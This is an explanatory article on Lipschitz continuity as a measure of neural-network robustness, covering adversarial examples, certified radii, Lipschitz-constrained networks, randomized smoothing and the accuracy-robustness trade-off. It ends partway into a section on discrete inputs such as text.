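# Lipschitz continuity as a measure of model robustness, and its limits on discrete inputs

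## What is Lipschitz continuity, and why is it called an analytical property?

Lipschitz continuity is a limit on how fast a function can change. A function has this property if there is a fixed number L such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. The condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), he wrote down a slightly more general form of it in 1864 while studying Fourier series, and about a decade later used it to establish when a differential equation has exactly one solution. A trained machine learning model is also a function, from images or sentences to numbers, and if its L is small, a small change to the input cannot change the output much. That makes L a natural measure of robustness, which is a model's ability to keep its predictions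 steady when someone or something disturbs its inputs slightly.

Many models lack this ability. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly. They used optimisation to search for the smallest pixel change that would produce a different label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually on purpose, so that the model errs.

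The search can be simple. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, then moved every pixel by 0.007 in that direction. This single step, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, changed the label that GoogLeNet, another well-known classifier, gave to a photograph.

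Ruling out such cases for a given photograph requires a proof that no image close to it gets a different label. There are far too many close images to check one by one, so the proof has to rely on properties of the function itself. It also needs an exact definition of "close".

### Distances between inputs

A metric assigns a distance to every pair of points and meets three conditions. The distance is zero only between identical points, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality).

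An image is a long list of numbers, or vector, and the distance between two images is usually measured by the norm, or length, of their difference. Strings of characters need other metrics. Two of the most common are the number of positions at which two strings differ and the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

| Distance | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | the square root of the sum of the squared differences | (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 apart |
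| ℓ∞ (maximum) | the largest difference in any single coordinate | (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 4 apart |
| Hamming | the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ | "stare" and "tares" are 5 apart |
| Edit (Levenshtein) | the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other | "stare" and "tares" are 2 apart: delete the first "s", add one at the end |

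The choice of norm affects the measured size of a change. The change Goodfellow and his co-authors made to their photograph has size 0.007 in the ℓ∞ norm, however many pixels the photograph has. In the ℓ2 norm, its size grows with the square root of the number of pixel values and is about 2.7 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Even for inputs that are plain vectors of numbers, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) call the choice of an adequate metric an open problem in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*.

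### The Lipschitz condition

Given a metric on the inputs and a metric on the outputs, a function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that

d(f(x), f(x')) ≤ L · d(x, x') for all inputs x and x'.

The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L that satisfies this condition. Equivalently, it is the smallest upper bound, over all pairs of distinct inputs, on the distance between their outputs divided by the distance between the inputs.

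The absolute value |x| is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1, even though it has a sharp corner at 0, because |x| and |x'| are never further apart than x and x'. The square root of |x| is continuous and flattens out as x grows, but it is not Lipschitz continuous because it is too steep near 0. Moving from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by 0.1, which is 10 times the change in input, and moving from 0 to 0.0001 changes it by 0.01, which is 100 times the change in input. This ratio grows without limit closer to 0, so no constant L can bound it.

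Away from 0, the slope of the square root is bounded. Between 1 and 4 it is never more than 1/2, so the function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 on that interval. A constant that covers only the pairs inside some region is called a local Lipschitz constant, while the global constant covers all pairs. Both are worst cases, but the local constant is taken over fewer pairs, so it is never larger than the global one and is often much smaller. This makes it useful for questions about one particular input. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) gives a way to turn the local constant around an input into a distance within which the network's classification cannot change.

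A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the metrics used for its inputs and outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear models shows why. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of n inputs and every weight has size m. If someone moves each input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by ε·m·n. With 150,528 inputs (the 224-by-224 colour image again), weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the rise is about 10.5. The model's Lipschitz constant is m·n, or about 1,505, under the ℓ∞ norm and m·√n, or about 3.9, under the ℓ2 norm. Both constants describe the same model and allow the same rise of 10.5. Reporting that a network has a Lipschitz constant of 4 therefore gives very little information without the metrics.

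### Scores, margins and labels

A classifier's score function gives each class a number, and the classifier returns the class with the highest number as the label. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. If a photograph gets 4.1 for "dog", 2.3 for "ostrich" and −0.5 for "truck", the label is "dog" and the margin is 1.8.

Brau and colleagues call a classifier ε-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every input within distance ε of x. This definition requires the label to be stable, but not correct. For example, a classifier that labels a photograph of a dog "ostrich" is ε-robust at that photograph if it also labels every image within ε of it "ostrich".

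A classifier that maps images directly to labels can be Lipschitz continuous only if it gives every image the same label. To see why, suppose the distance between two labels is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ, and that a classifier with Lipschitz constant L gives different labels to two images a distance D apart. We can divide the straight line between the images into N equal steps, with N larger than L·D. Each step has length D/N, so the labels at its two ends are at most L·D/N apart. This is less than 1, so the labels must be the same. The label therefore stays the same from each step to the next, and the two images must share a label, which contradicts the assumption that their labels differ.

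Zhou and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which a function that gives different labels to different parts of the input space cannot even be continuous. The inputs in their proof fill a box of real numbers. A box is connected, meaning all in one piece, so such a function must jump somewhere.

A classifier's scores can change gradually from favouring "dog" to favouring "ostrich", even though its label switches abruptly. So when people say that a classifier is Lipschitz, they mean that its score function is. If the scores can only change slowly, the input must move some minimum distance to close a wide margin between them. Dividing the margin by a suitable multiple of L gives a radius within which the label provably stays the same.

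### Analytical, statistical and empirical robustness

In *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) call Lipschitz continuity "an analytical property" of a model. They contrast it with statistical properties such as knowledge continuity, their own proposal, which averages over the data. An analytical property is a property of the function itself, over all of its inputs. Computing a Lipschitz constant requires the function, the set of possible inputs and the metrics on inputs and outputs, but no training set, correct labels or information about how often each input occurs. Every pair of inputs counts equally, and the constant is set by the largest ratio of output distance to input distance across all pairs.

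Suppose f is 0 from x = 0 to x = 0.5, rises steadily to 1 at x = 0.5001, and stays at 1 until x = 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 10,000 because the worst pair of points lies in the steep stretch, even though f is flat over 99.99% of the interval. The constant would be the same if no real input ever fell in that stretch. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) makes the general criticism that a single pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily large even when the function is nearly constant everywhere else.

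A small constant therefore rules out adversarial examples, at least where the margin is wide enough, but a large constant does not show that any exist or that anyone would run into them. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) calls a large value uninformative for that reason. For a real network, people can usually compute only an upper bound on the constant, which may be larger than the constant itself. Szegedy and colleagues, who calculated such bounds layer by layer for AlexNet, had already warned that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist.

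Statistical properties hold on average, or with some probability, over the data distribution, which describes how likely inputs and their labels are to occur in the task. Examples are ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy, which Brau and colleagues define as the probability that the model labels an input from the distribution correctly and is ε-robust at that input. Both can change when the distribution changes, even if the model stays the same. For the function with the steep stretch, an input that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on that stretch, but if the distribution only includes inputs between 0.5 and 0.5001, every input lands there.

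The gap between average and worst case matters in practice. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks to read handwritten digits, and the networks misread about 2% of the test digits. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 to the pixels barely changed the error rates, which were 2.2% to 2.6%. Distortions of about the same average size, optimised against each network, raised the error rate to 100%. The networks would have looked robust to anyone who tested them with random noise alone. But an attacker does not pick distortions at random, which is the main reason to want a guarantee that covers every input.

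Most published robustness figures are of a third kind, empirical figures, which measure how a model performs against attacks that have been tried. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier partly on adversarial examples from their one-step method, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is a large improvement against one attack, but it isn't evidence of robustness to untested attacks. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that many later defences turned out to work by hiding gradients (the slopes that point towards harmful changes) from the attacker, and that stronger attacks got around them.

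Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten classes) that Bunzel (2026) lists in *VanillaBench* labels 93.6% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Such figures depend on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four robust classifiers of everyday photographs under two attacks, with the same images and the same limit on the changes. One of the four, a ResNet-101, kept 46.5% accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The other three scored 1.6 to 2.5 points lower under AutoAttack. An empirical figure is thus an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy over the test images,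 since adding a fifth attack to the four could never raise it and might lower it.

A known Lipschitz constant does not depend on anyone's skill at devising attacks, and it holds whoever chooses the inputs. But Sun and colleagues object to it as a general measure of robustness for two reasons. First, inputs may lack a suitable metric; they argue that language, for example, has no natural distance between sentences. Second, the Lipschitz condition covers inputs that have no correct label, such as a random identifier string in sentiment classification or pure noise in a task that tells dogs from cats.

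## How does a Lipschitz bound guarantee a prediction, and what does the guarantee cost?

Sun and colleagues' two objections largely do not apply to the photographs in a standard test set, because the photographs are vectors of numbers and each has a label. If a Lipschitz bound works well on any kind of input, it should work well on these. Most of the evidence about its benefits and drawbacks comes from image classifiers.

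### From the margin to a certified radius

Suppose a classifier's score function has Lipschitz constant L, with the same ℓp norm measuring distances between inputs and between lists of scores. The classifier labels a photograph "dog", with a margin of M over the runner-up. Moving the photograph by a distance of at most r then moves the list of scores by at most L·r. For the label to change, another class has to catch up with "dog", so the gap between their scores has to shrink by at least M.

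How far that gap can shrink depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, every score may change by L·r at once, so "dog" can fall by L·r while the runner-up rises by L·r, and the gap shrinks by 2·L·r. Under ℓ2, the two changes share a budget, because the sum of their squares cannot exceed (L·r)². The worst case is an even split, with each score moving by L·r/√2, and the gap shrinks by √2·L·r. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, covers all values of p together: the gap shrinks by at most 2^(1/q)·L·r, where q is the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. (For ℓ2, q is 2. For ℓ∞, q is 1.) As long as this is less than M, no class can overtake "dog", which gives a certified radius of

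r = M / (L · 2^(1/q)).

Brau and colleagues build their tutorial around this theorem. If the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.3, the margin is 0.7. Under the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is then 0.7/√2, or about 0.495, for L = 1 and about 0.01 for L = 50.

The difference is large in practice. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A radius of 0.495 covers a change of two brightness steps (out of 256) in all 3,072 numbers at once, while a radius of 0.01 covers a change of one step in at most six of them.

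The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying every score by 50 would multiply both by 50 and leave the radius unchanged, so a large margin alone doesn't guarantee a large radius. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers and one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but its margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same picture.

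### Why multiplying the layers' constants gives a loose bound

To use the theorem, we need a value for L. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which is a function. If the first layer at most triples distances and the second at most doubles them, together they multiply distances by at most six. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the general rule that a chain's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. This product is easy to calculate, but *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that finding the exact constant is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

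The product of the layers' constants can be too large because it treats every layer as stretching its input by the maximum amount. Suppose the first layer multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 10 and divides the vertical one by 10, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together return every point to where it started, so their true constant is 1. A certified radius based on the product would be 100 times too small. The overestimate also compounds with depth. If each of 20 layers contributes a factor 1.5 times too large, the product is more than 3,000 times too large.

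*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) showed that training cannot always remove this slack. A network can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU is a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The true constant of |x| is 1, but the product under ℓ∞ is 2, because the second layer adds two numbers and the calculation allows both to rise together, although one of them is always 0. The paper proves that no chain of linear layers and ReLUs can compute |x| with a product below 2. The product limits how much a function can bend in total, so no finite product is enough for a network to follow an entire sine wave, even though its constant is also 1.

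They also saw the effect in practice when they trained a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and penalised large products. Adding some penalty enlarged the region they could certify, but increasing it made the network less accurate on unaltered digits, and eventually the certified region stopped growing. Extra layers helped only a little.

This is a serious objection to a way of calculating L, as Huster and colleagues intended. In the same paper, they argued that accurate classifiers with small constants exist, and called for networks with tight bounds. Some later work improves the calculation. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives an upper bound provably better than the product, although it still uses global constants, which can be conservative. But most researchers in the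 area have changed the networks instead.

### Networks with a constant of 1

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input, which preserves every ℓ2 distance, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. A hundred such matrices in a row also have a constant of 1, so multiplying the constants of these layers gives their exact combined constant. The activation functions between them must also have a constant of at most 1 and should preserve as much distance as possible. ReLU preserves distance poorly because it erases all differences among negative numbers. Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, which only rearranges numbers by sorting them within small groups. They proved that networks of this kind can approximate any Lipschitz function that outputs a single number, including the absolute value, which Huster and colleagues' ReLU networks failed on. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof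 is for ℓ∞ and does not carry over directly to ℓ2, the norm that most certificates use.

An ordinary training step does not keep a matrix orthogonal. Cisse and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the weights back towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Later designs train unrestricted numbers and use a formula to turn them into an orthogonal matrix, which adds computation in every layer at every training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) drops the formula and moves each matrix along the curved surface formed by the orthogonal matrices. Because the steps are small, a few terms of a power series approximate this movement well enough. Once per pass through the data, each matrix is reset to the nearest orthogonal one.

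Hu and colleagues also had to avoid convolution, the usual way for an image network to combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. So their network shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

Attention, the central operation of the transformers behind language models and many large vision models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies the input by itself, so, like x², it gets steeper without limit as the input grows. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

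A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have tiny margins everywhere, in which case its certificates are correct but their radii are too small to be useful. Training therefore has to encourage wide margins. With L = 1 and a target radius of 0.14 in ℓ2, the correct class's score needs a lead of 0.14·√2, or about 0.2. The hinge loss, a common choice, penalizes any shortfall from that lead and is zero once the lead is wide enough. Other losses subtract a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so the model has to learn a larger lead to compensate.

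### What the guarantee saves

Once such a network exists, a certificate takes almost no extra compute. The network already computes its scores in one forward pass (a single run on the image), and one division then gives the radius. The result is deterministic, and it holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) emphasises this last point, arguing that certification ends the cycle in which each new defence is broken by a new attack.

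The other approaches all lack at least one of these advantages. Adversarial training, the standard empirical defence, searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains the model on the altered image. The resulting model may be very robust, but the search is only approximate, so it can't prove this.

Formal verification gives proofs for ordinary networks. It translates the network and the permitted changes into a system of constraints, and a solver searches for a permitted change that alters the label. Deciding whether such a change exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the computation required grows with the number of neurons. Faster verifiers simplify the constraints but sometimes return "unknown".

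Randomized smoothing is the main rival. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and returns the label that wins the vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two labels win with probabilities pA and pB, the certified ℓ2 radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. This is a Lipschitz argument too. Averaging over noise flattens any function, and Brau and colleagues show that the formula follows from the resulting Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. No one needs to know anything about the network inside, so the method works with almost any model.

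But the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, which Hu and colleagues say takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image. This is why most evaluations use 1,000 test images or fewer. A certificate can also be false, though researchers usually keep the probability of this below 0.1%. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) are more favourable to smoothing in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. They point out that the noisy copies can run in parallel, while Lipschitz methods support fewer architectures and often certify smaller radii.

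A guarantee described as deterministic can still fail in practice, because the theorem is about real numbers and the certifier is a computer program. Tobler and colleagues formally checked the program behind GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method, and found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though more than 98.42% of the images had adversarial examples within that distance. One common source of error is the power method, which estimates a layer's constant by approaching the true value from below. Stopping it early gives too small an L and therefore too large a radius. Procedures that approach from above avoid this.

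### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The usual measure is certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy over the test set, whereas an attack can only give an upper bound.

Hu and colleagues report results for their own network, LipNeXt, and for three earlier ones: AOL by Prach and Lampert, LiResNet by some of the same researchers as LipNeXt, and BRONet by Lai and colleagues. All radii are in the ℓ2 norm. Researchers usually use 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. "Generated images" are training pictures made by an image generator.

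| Test set | Model | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% | – |
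| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, for radius 0.14 | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LiResNet, for radius 1 | 51 million | no | 18.8% | – | – | – | 14.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, for radius 1 | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

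These self-reported figures for LipNeXt show real progress at radius 1 on ImageNet, where earlier Lipschitz networks barely worked. At smaller radii, the gains are modest for the size of the model. LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but certifies only half a percentage point more of ImageNet at radius 0.14, though it was trained without generated images.

The radii are small. A distance of 0.14 on a CIFAR-10 picture allows one colour value to change by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values to change by less than one step each. In the AutoAttack tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change every value by up to eight steps, which can add up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. The 81.7% here is therefore not directly comparable with the 75.28% that the most robust model in Bunzel's list keeps under AutoAttack. Goodfellow and colleagues changed their ImageNet photograph by an ℓ2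 distance of about 2.7, which even a radius of 1 would not have covered. More generally, Cullen and colleagues point out that current certificates are often too small to rule out imperceptible adversarial changes.

More training data improves certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert studied this relationship on CIFAR-10. According to Brau and colleagues, they found that each doubling of the data adds about five percentage points.

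### A limit under the ℓ∞ norm

All the certified figures above are for ℓ2. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang et al., 2022) gives a reason why ℓ∞ has been harder. It studies inputs that are lists of d zeros and ones. Any two different lists are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a classifier could in principle have a certified radius of up to 1/2 around each of them. The paper then considers standard Lipschitz networks, which consist of linear layers with bounded norms and activation functions that treat each number separately. For any labelling rule that depends only on how many ones the list contains (such as whether ones are in the majority) and assigns at least two different labels, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can achieve a certified radius above 1/(2d).

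For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, that limit is about 0.0006. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why standard Lipschitz networks do badly even on such an easy task. The theorem proves only that each rule has a bad dataset, so it does not establish that MNIST is one.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that other Lipschitz classifiers reach the best possible radius on every dataset of this kind, so the failure is specific to one construction in one norm, as it was for Huster and colleagues' absolute value example. This is of limited help to someone who wants an ℓ∞ guarantee today, because the standard construction is the one that most people know how to train. An ℓ2 certificate can be converted to an ℓ∞ one, but the radius has to be divided by the square root of the number of inputs, as Cullen and colleagues' comparison of norms implies.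 On CIFAR-10, this reduces a radius of 0.14 to 0.0025.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A different line of work asks whether a network of ordinary size can have a small Lipschitz constant at all while fitting its training data closely. Suppose there are n training examples with d inputs each, and the labels contain some random noise. A network with p parameters fits the examples more closely than the noise should allow, which means that it has memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke proved that its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of the order of

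√(n·d / p).

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) restates and extends this result. Both proofs rely on counting functions. If a fixed function has a small Lipschitz constant L, its outputs stay close to their average for nearly all inputs, so it is very unlikely to match random noise at n separate points. Under Bubeck and Sellke's assumptions, the probability shrinks roughly like e^(−n·d/L²). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about n·d/L², and rearranging this gives the formula.

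For a Lipschitz constant of about 1, the network therefore needs on the order of n·d parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, so n·d is about 154 million, or about 3,000 parameters per image. On this view, ordinary networks are fragile in large part because they are too small.

Wu and colleagues showed that the requirement depends heavily on Bubeck and Sellke's assumption that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that Lipschitz functions of the inputs concentrate around their averages as tightly as they would if the inputs were spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Real images may not satisfy this assumption. Without it, they could prove only that the Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of √(n/p), so about as many parameters as examples might be enough. They note that networks with about a million parameters do fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

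They also proved a second bound, of the order of n^(1/d), that holds however many parameters the model has. It implies that more data can make a smooth fit impossible, but it has no practical effect for images of any realistic size. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and raising it to 2 would take 2^3072 images.

Neither law is a strong reason to give up on Lipschitz bounds for images. Both apply only to models that memorise noise, such as mislabelled examples, and the larger LipNeXt models exceed even the stricter parameter requirement for CIFAR-10. The theorems show only that having enough parameters is necessary, and it turns out not to be sufficient. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 without adding data, its accuracy on unaltered images kept rising while its certified accuracy fell. Adding generated images to the training data solved that problem. On a 400-class subset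 of ImageNet, which has more training images, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The table of certified accuracies shows a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered pictures. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt correctly labels 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures when trained for a radius of 0.14, but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Among the CIFAR-10 models trained without generated images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 and the lowest accuracy on unaltered pictures.

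Some researchers concluded that this trade-off is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a data distribution on which every highly accurate classifier must do badly under small ℓ∞ changes to the input, and suggested that accuracy and robustness may conflict. The same would be true of real images if images of different classes were very close together or overlapped, because a classifier that kept the same label around one image would then mislabel a nearby image of another class.

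In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do. For every image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

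| Dataset | Smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label | Smallest distance between two training images with different labels | Usual size of attack | Distance between training images, as a multiple of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
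| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

In every case the distance is at least three times the usual size of attack. An attack of that size therefore cannot move an image halfway to an image of another class. Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few examples to get these numbers. In SVHN they removed three of the 73,257 examples, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. In Restricted ImageNet the exceptions were three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

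Huster and colleagues had found much the same in ℓ2 distance. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away. Half that distance, 2.29, is more than five times the radius at which LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of the test set. Yang and colleagues also proved that when classes are separated this way, there is always a classifier that is accurate, robust and locally Lipschitz.

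So the geometry of these datasets does not force the trade-off, and the remaining problem is one of learning. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods of the time did far better on training images than on test images, and that dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, narrowed the gap for two of the methods. Prach and Lampert also conclude that robust classifiers that generalise well exist but are hard to learn. Huster and colleagues had the opposite problem in 2018 with small networks, whose certificates were about as poor on training images as on new ones, but networks have since become large enough to overfit.

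These measurements cover only the images in the datasets, which are fairly clean, and a larger sample might contain images of a dog and a cat that are much closer together. Proving that a good classifier exists is also little help in finding it. Still, anyone who argues that accuracy and small-radius robustness are incompatible on images now needs a reason other than classes being too close together.

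### Stability and correctness

Even with a perfect certificate, a prediction may be wrong, because the theorem, like the definition of ε-robustness, does not use the correct label. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label with the same confidence for every input. All its predictions are certified, but they contain no information about the input.

Certified accuracy hides this gap because it counts only correct predictions, which can be checked on a test set but not in deployment, where the true labels are unknown. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a certified radius of 0.3, and an attacker moves it by 0.5, far enough that the model labels it "ostrich". The user sees only the altered photograph, which may well have its own certificate, with a radius of 0.15. Cullen and colleagues insist that a certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest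 input with a different label, although researchers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For the altered photograph, the nearest input with a different label may be one the model labels correctly. A user therefore cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with the picture.

They also argue that certificates can make systems less secure. An attacker who can see the certified radii learns where not to search. A user who reads "guaranteed" may drop other precautions, although the guarantee applies to only one norm and one radius, and may not cover a slight rotation of the picture. They accept that some protection is better than none, but argue that the way people present these methods is likely to produce "security theatre".

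The complaint about presentation seems fair, but the certificate for the altered photograph is more useful than Cullen and colleagues' emphasis suggests. Suppose the user knows that no attacker can move a picture by more than 0.1. The altered photograph has a certified radius of 0.15, so every picture within 0.1 of it gets the same label, including the original. The attacker therefore cannot have changed the model's answer, and if that answer is wrong, it would have been wrong without the attack. Cullen and colleagues grant that the prediction stays constant under such a limit. But the limit is hard to know, since attackers choose how much to change a picture.

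## What happens to the Lipschitz condition when inputs are discrete?

Text is a discrete input, meaning that there are gaps between its possible values. No string lies between "cat" and "car", for example. Computer programs and serial numbers are also discrete. Strictly speaking, so are digital photographs, because their brightness has only 256 levels, but these steps are so small that treating brightness as continuous introduces little error.

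For a model that reads text of limited length, the difficulties in applying the Lipschitz condition are the choice of metric and the size of the constant. Sun and colleagues write that Lipschitz continuity "does not apply to non-metrizable domains such as language", and add that transformers are provably not Lipschitz, but neither claim is literally true of such a model.

### Every set has a metric

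Any set of inputs has at least one metric, although the term "non-metrizable" suggests otherwise. The discrete metric defines the distance between two inputs as 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. This distance is zero only between identical inputs and is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, because if x and z differ, any input y differs from at least one of them, so the path through y has length at least 1. Strings also have the Hamming and edit distances.

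Sun and colleagues use the word in a weaker and more reasonable sense, for spaces like language, where constructing a metric is hard.

The discrete metric doesn't give useful robustness certificates. A certified radius below 1 covers only the input itself. A radius of 1 or more covers every possible input, so a classifier with such a certificate at even one input must give every input the same label. A useful metric must place some inputs closer together than others. Hamming and edit distance do this, though whether strings that are close under these metrics should share a label is a separate question.

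### Why the property excludes almost nothing

A classifier that maps images directly to labels can be Lipschitz only if it gives every image the same label, since images can change in arbitrarily small steps. This argument fails for strings, because two different strings are at least 1 apart. Their labels are at most 1 apart (0 if they match, 1 if not), so any classifier on strings has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, even if someone picked each string's label by tossing a coin.

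The same holds for scores. Suppose different inputs are always at least 1 apart and no two lists of scores are more than B apart. Then for any two different inputs x and x',

d(f(x), f(x')) ≤ B ≤ B · d(x, x'),

so f is Lipschitz with a constant of at most B. Many classifiers output probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so they meet this condition automatically.

Under edit distance, a function on strings can fail to be Lipschitz only if both the strings' lengths and the scores can grow without limit. For example, suppose the score is the square of the string's length. Adding one letter to a string of 1,000 letters raises the score by 2,001, and the increase grows with the length, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Capping the length leaves finitely many strings, so the ratio of score change to edit distance has a finite maximum.

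Knowing that a text classifier is Lipschitz therefore gives no information about it, but the size of its constant can. With two classes, if the difference between their probabilities changes by at most K per unit of distance, a margin of M gives a certified radius of M/K. Hamming and edit distances are whole numbers, so different strings are at least 1 apart. The difference in probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so K is never more than 2. The margin is never more than 1, so K = 2 gives a radius of at most 1/2, which covers only the string itself. Certifying even one change requires K to be smaller than the margin.

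Some functions meet this requirement easily. For example, a classifier can label a string of 101 bits by its majority bit, using the share of ones and the share of zeros as the scores of the two classes. Flipping one bit changes the difference between the scores by 2/101. A string with 80 ones and 21 zeros has a margin of 59/101 and hence a certified radius of 29.5. This radius is exactly right, because 29 flips leave at least 51 ones, while 30 can leave only 50 and change the label.

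### Parity

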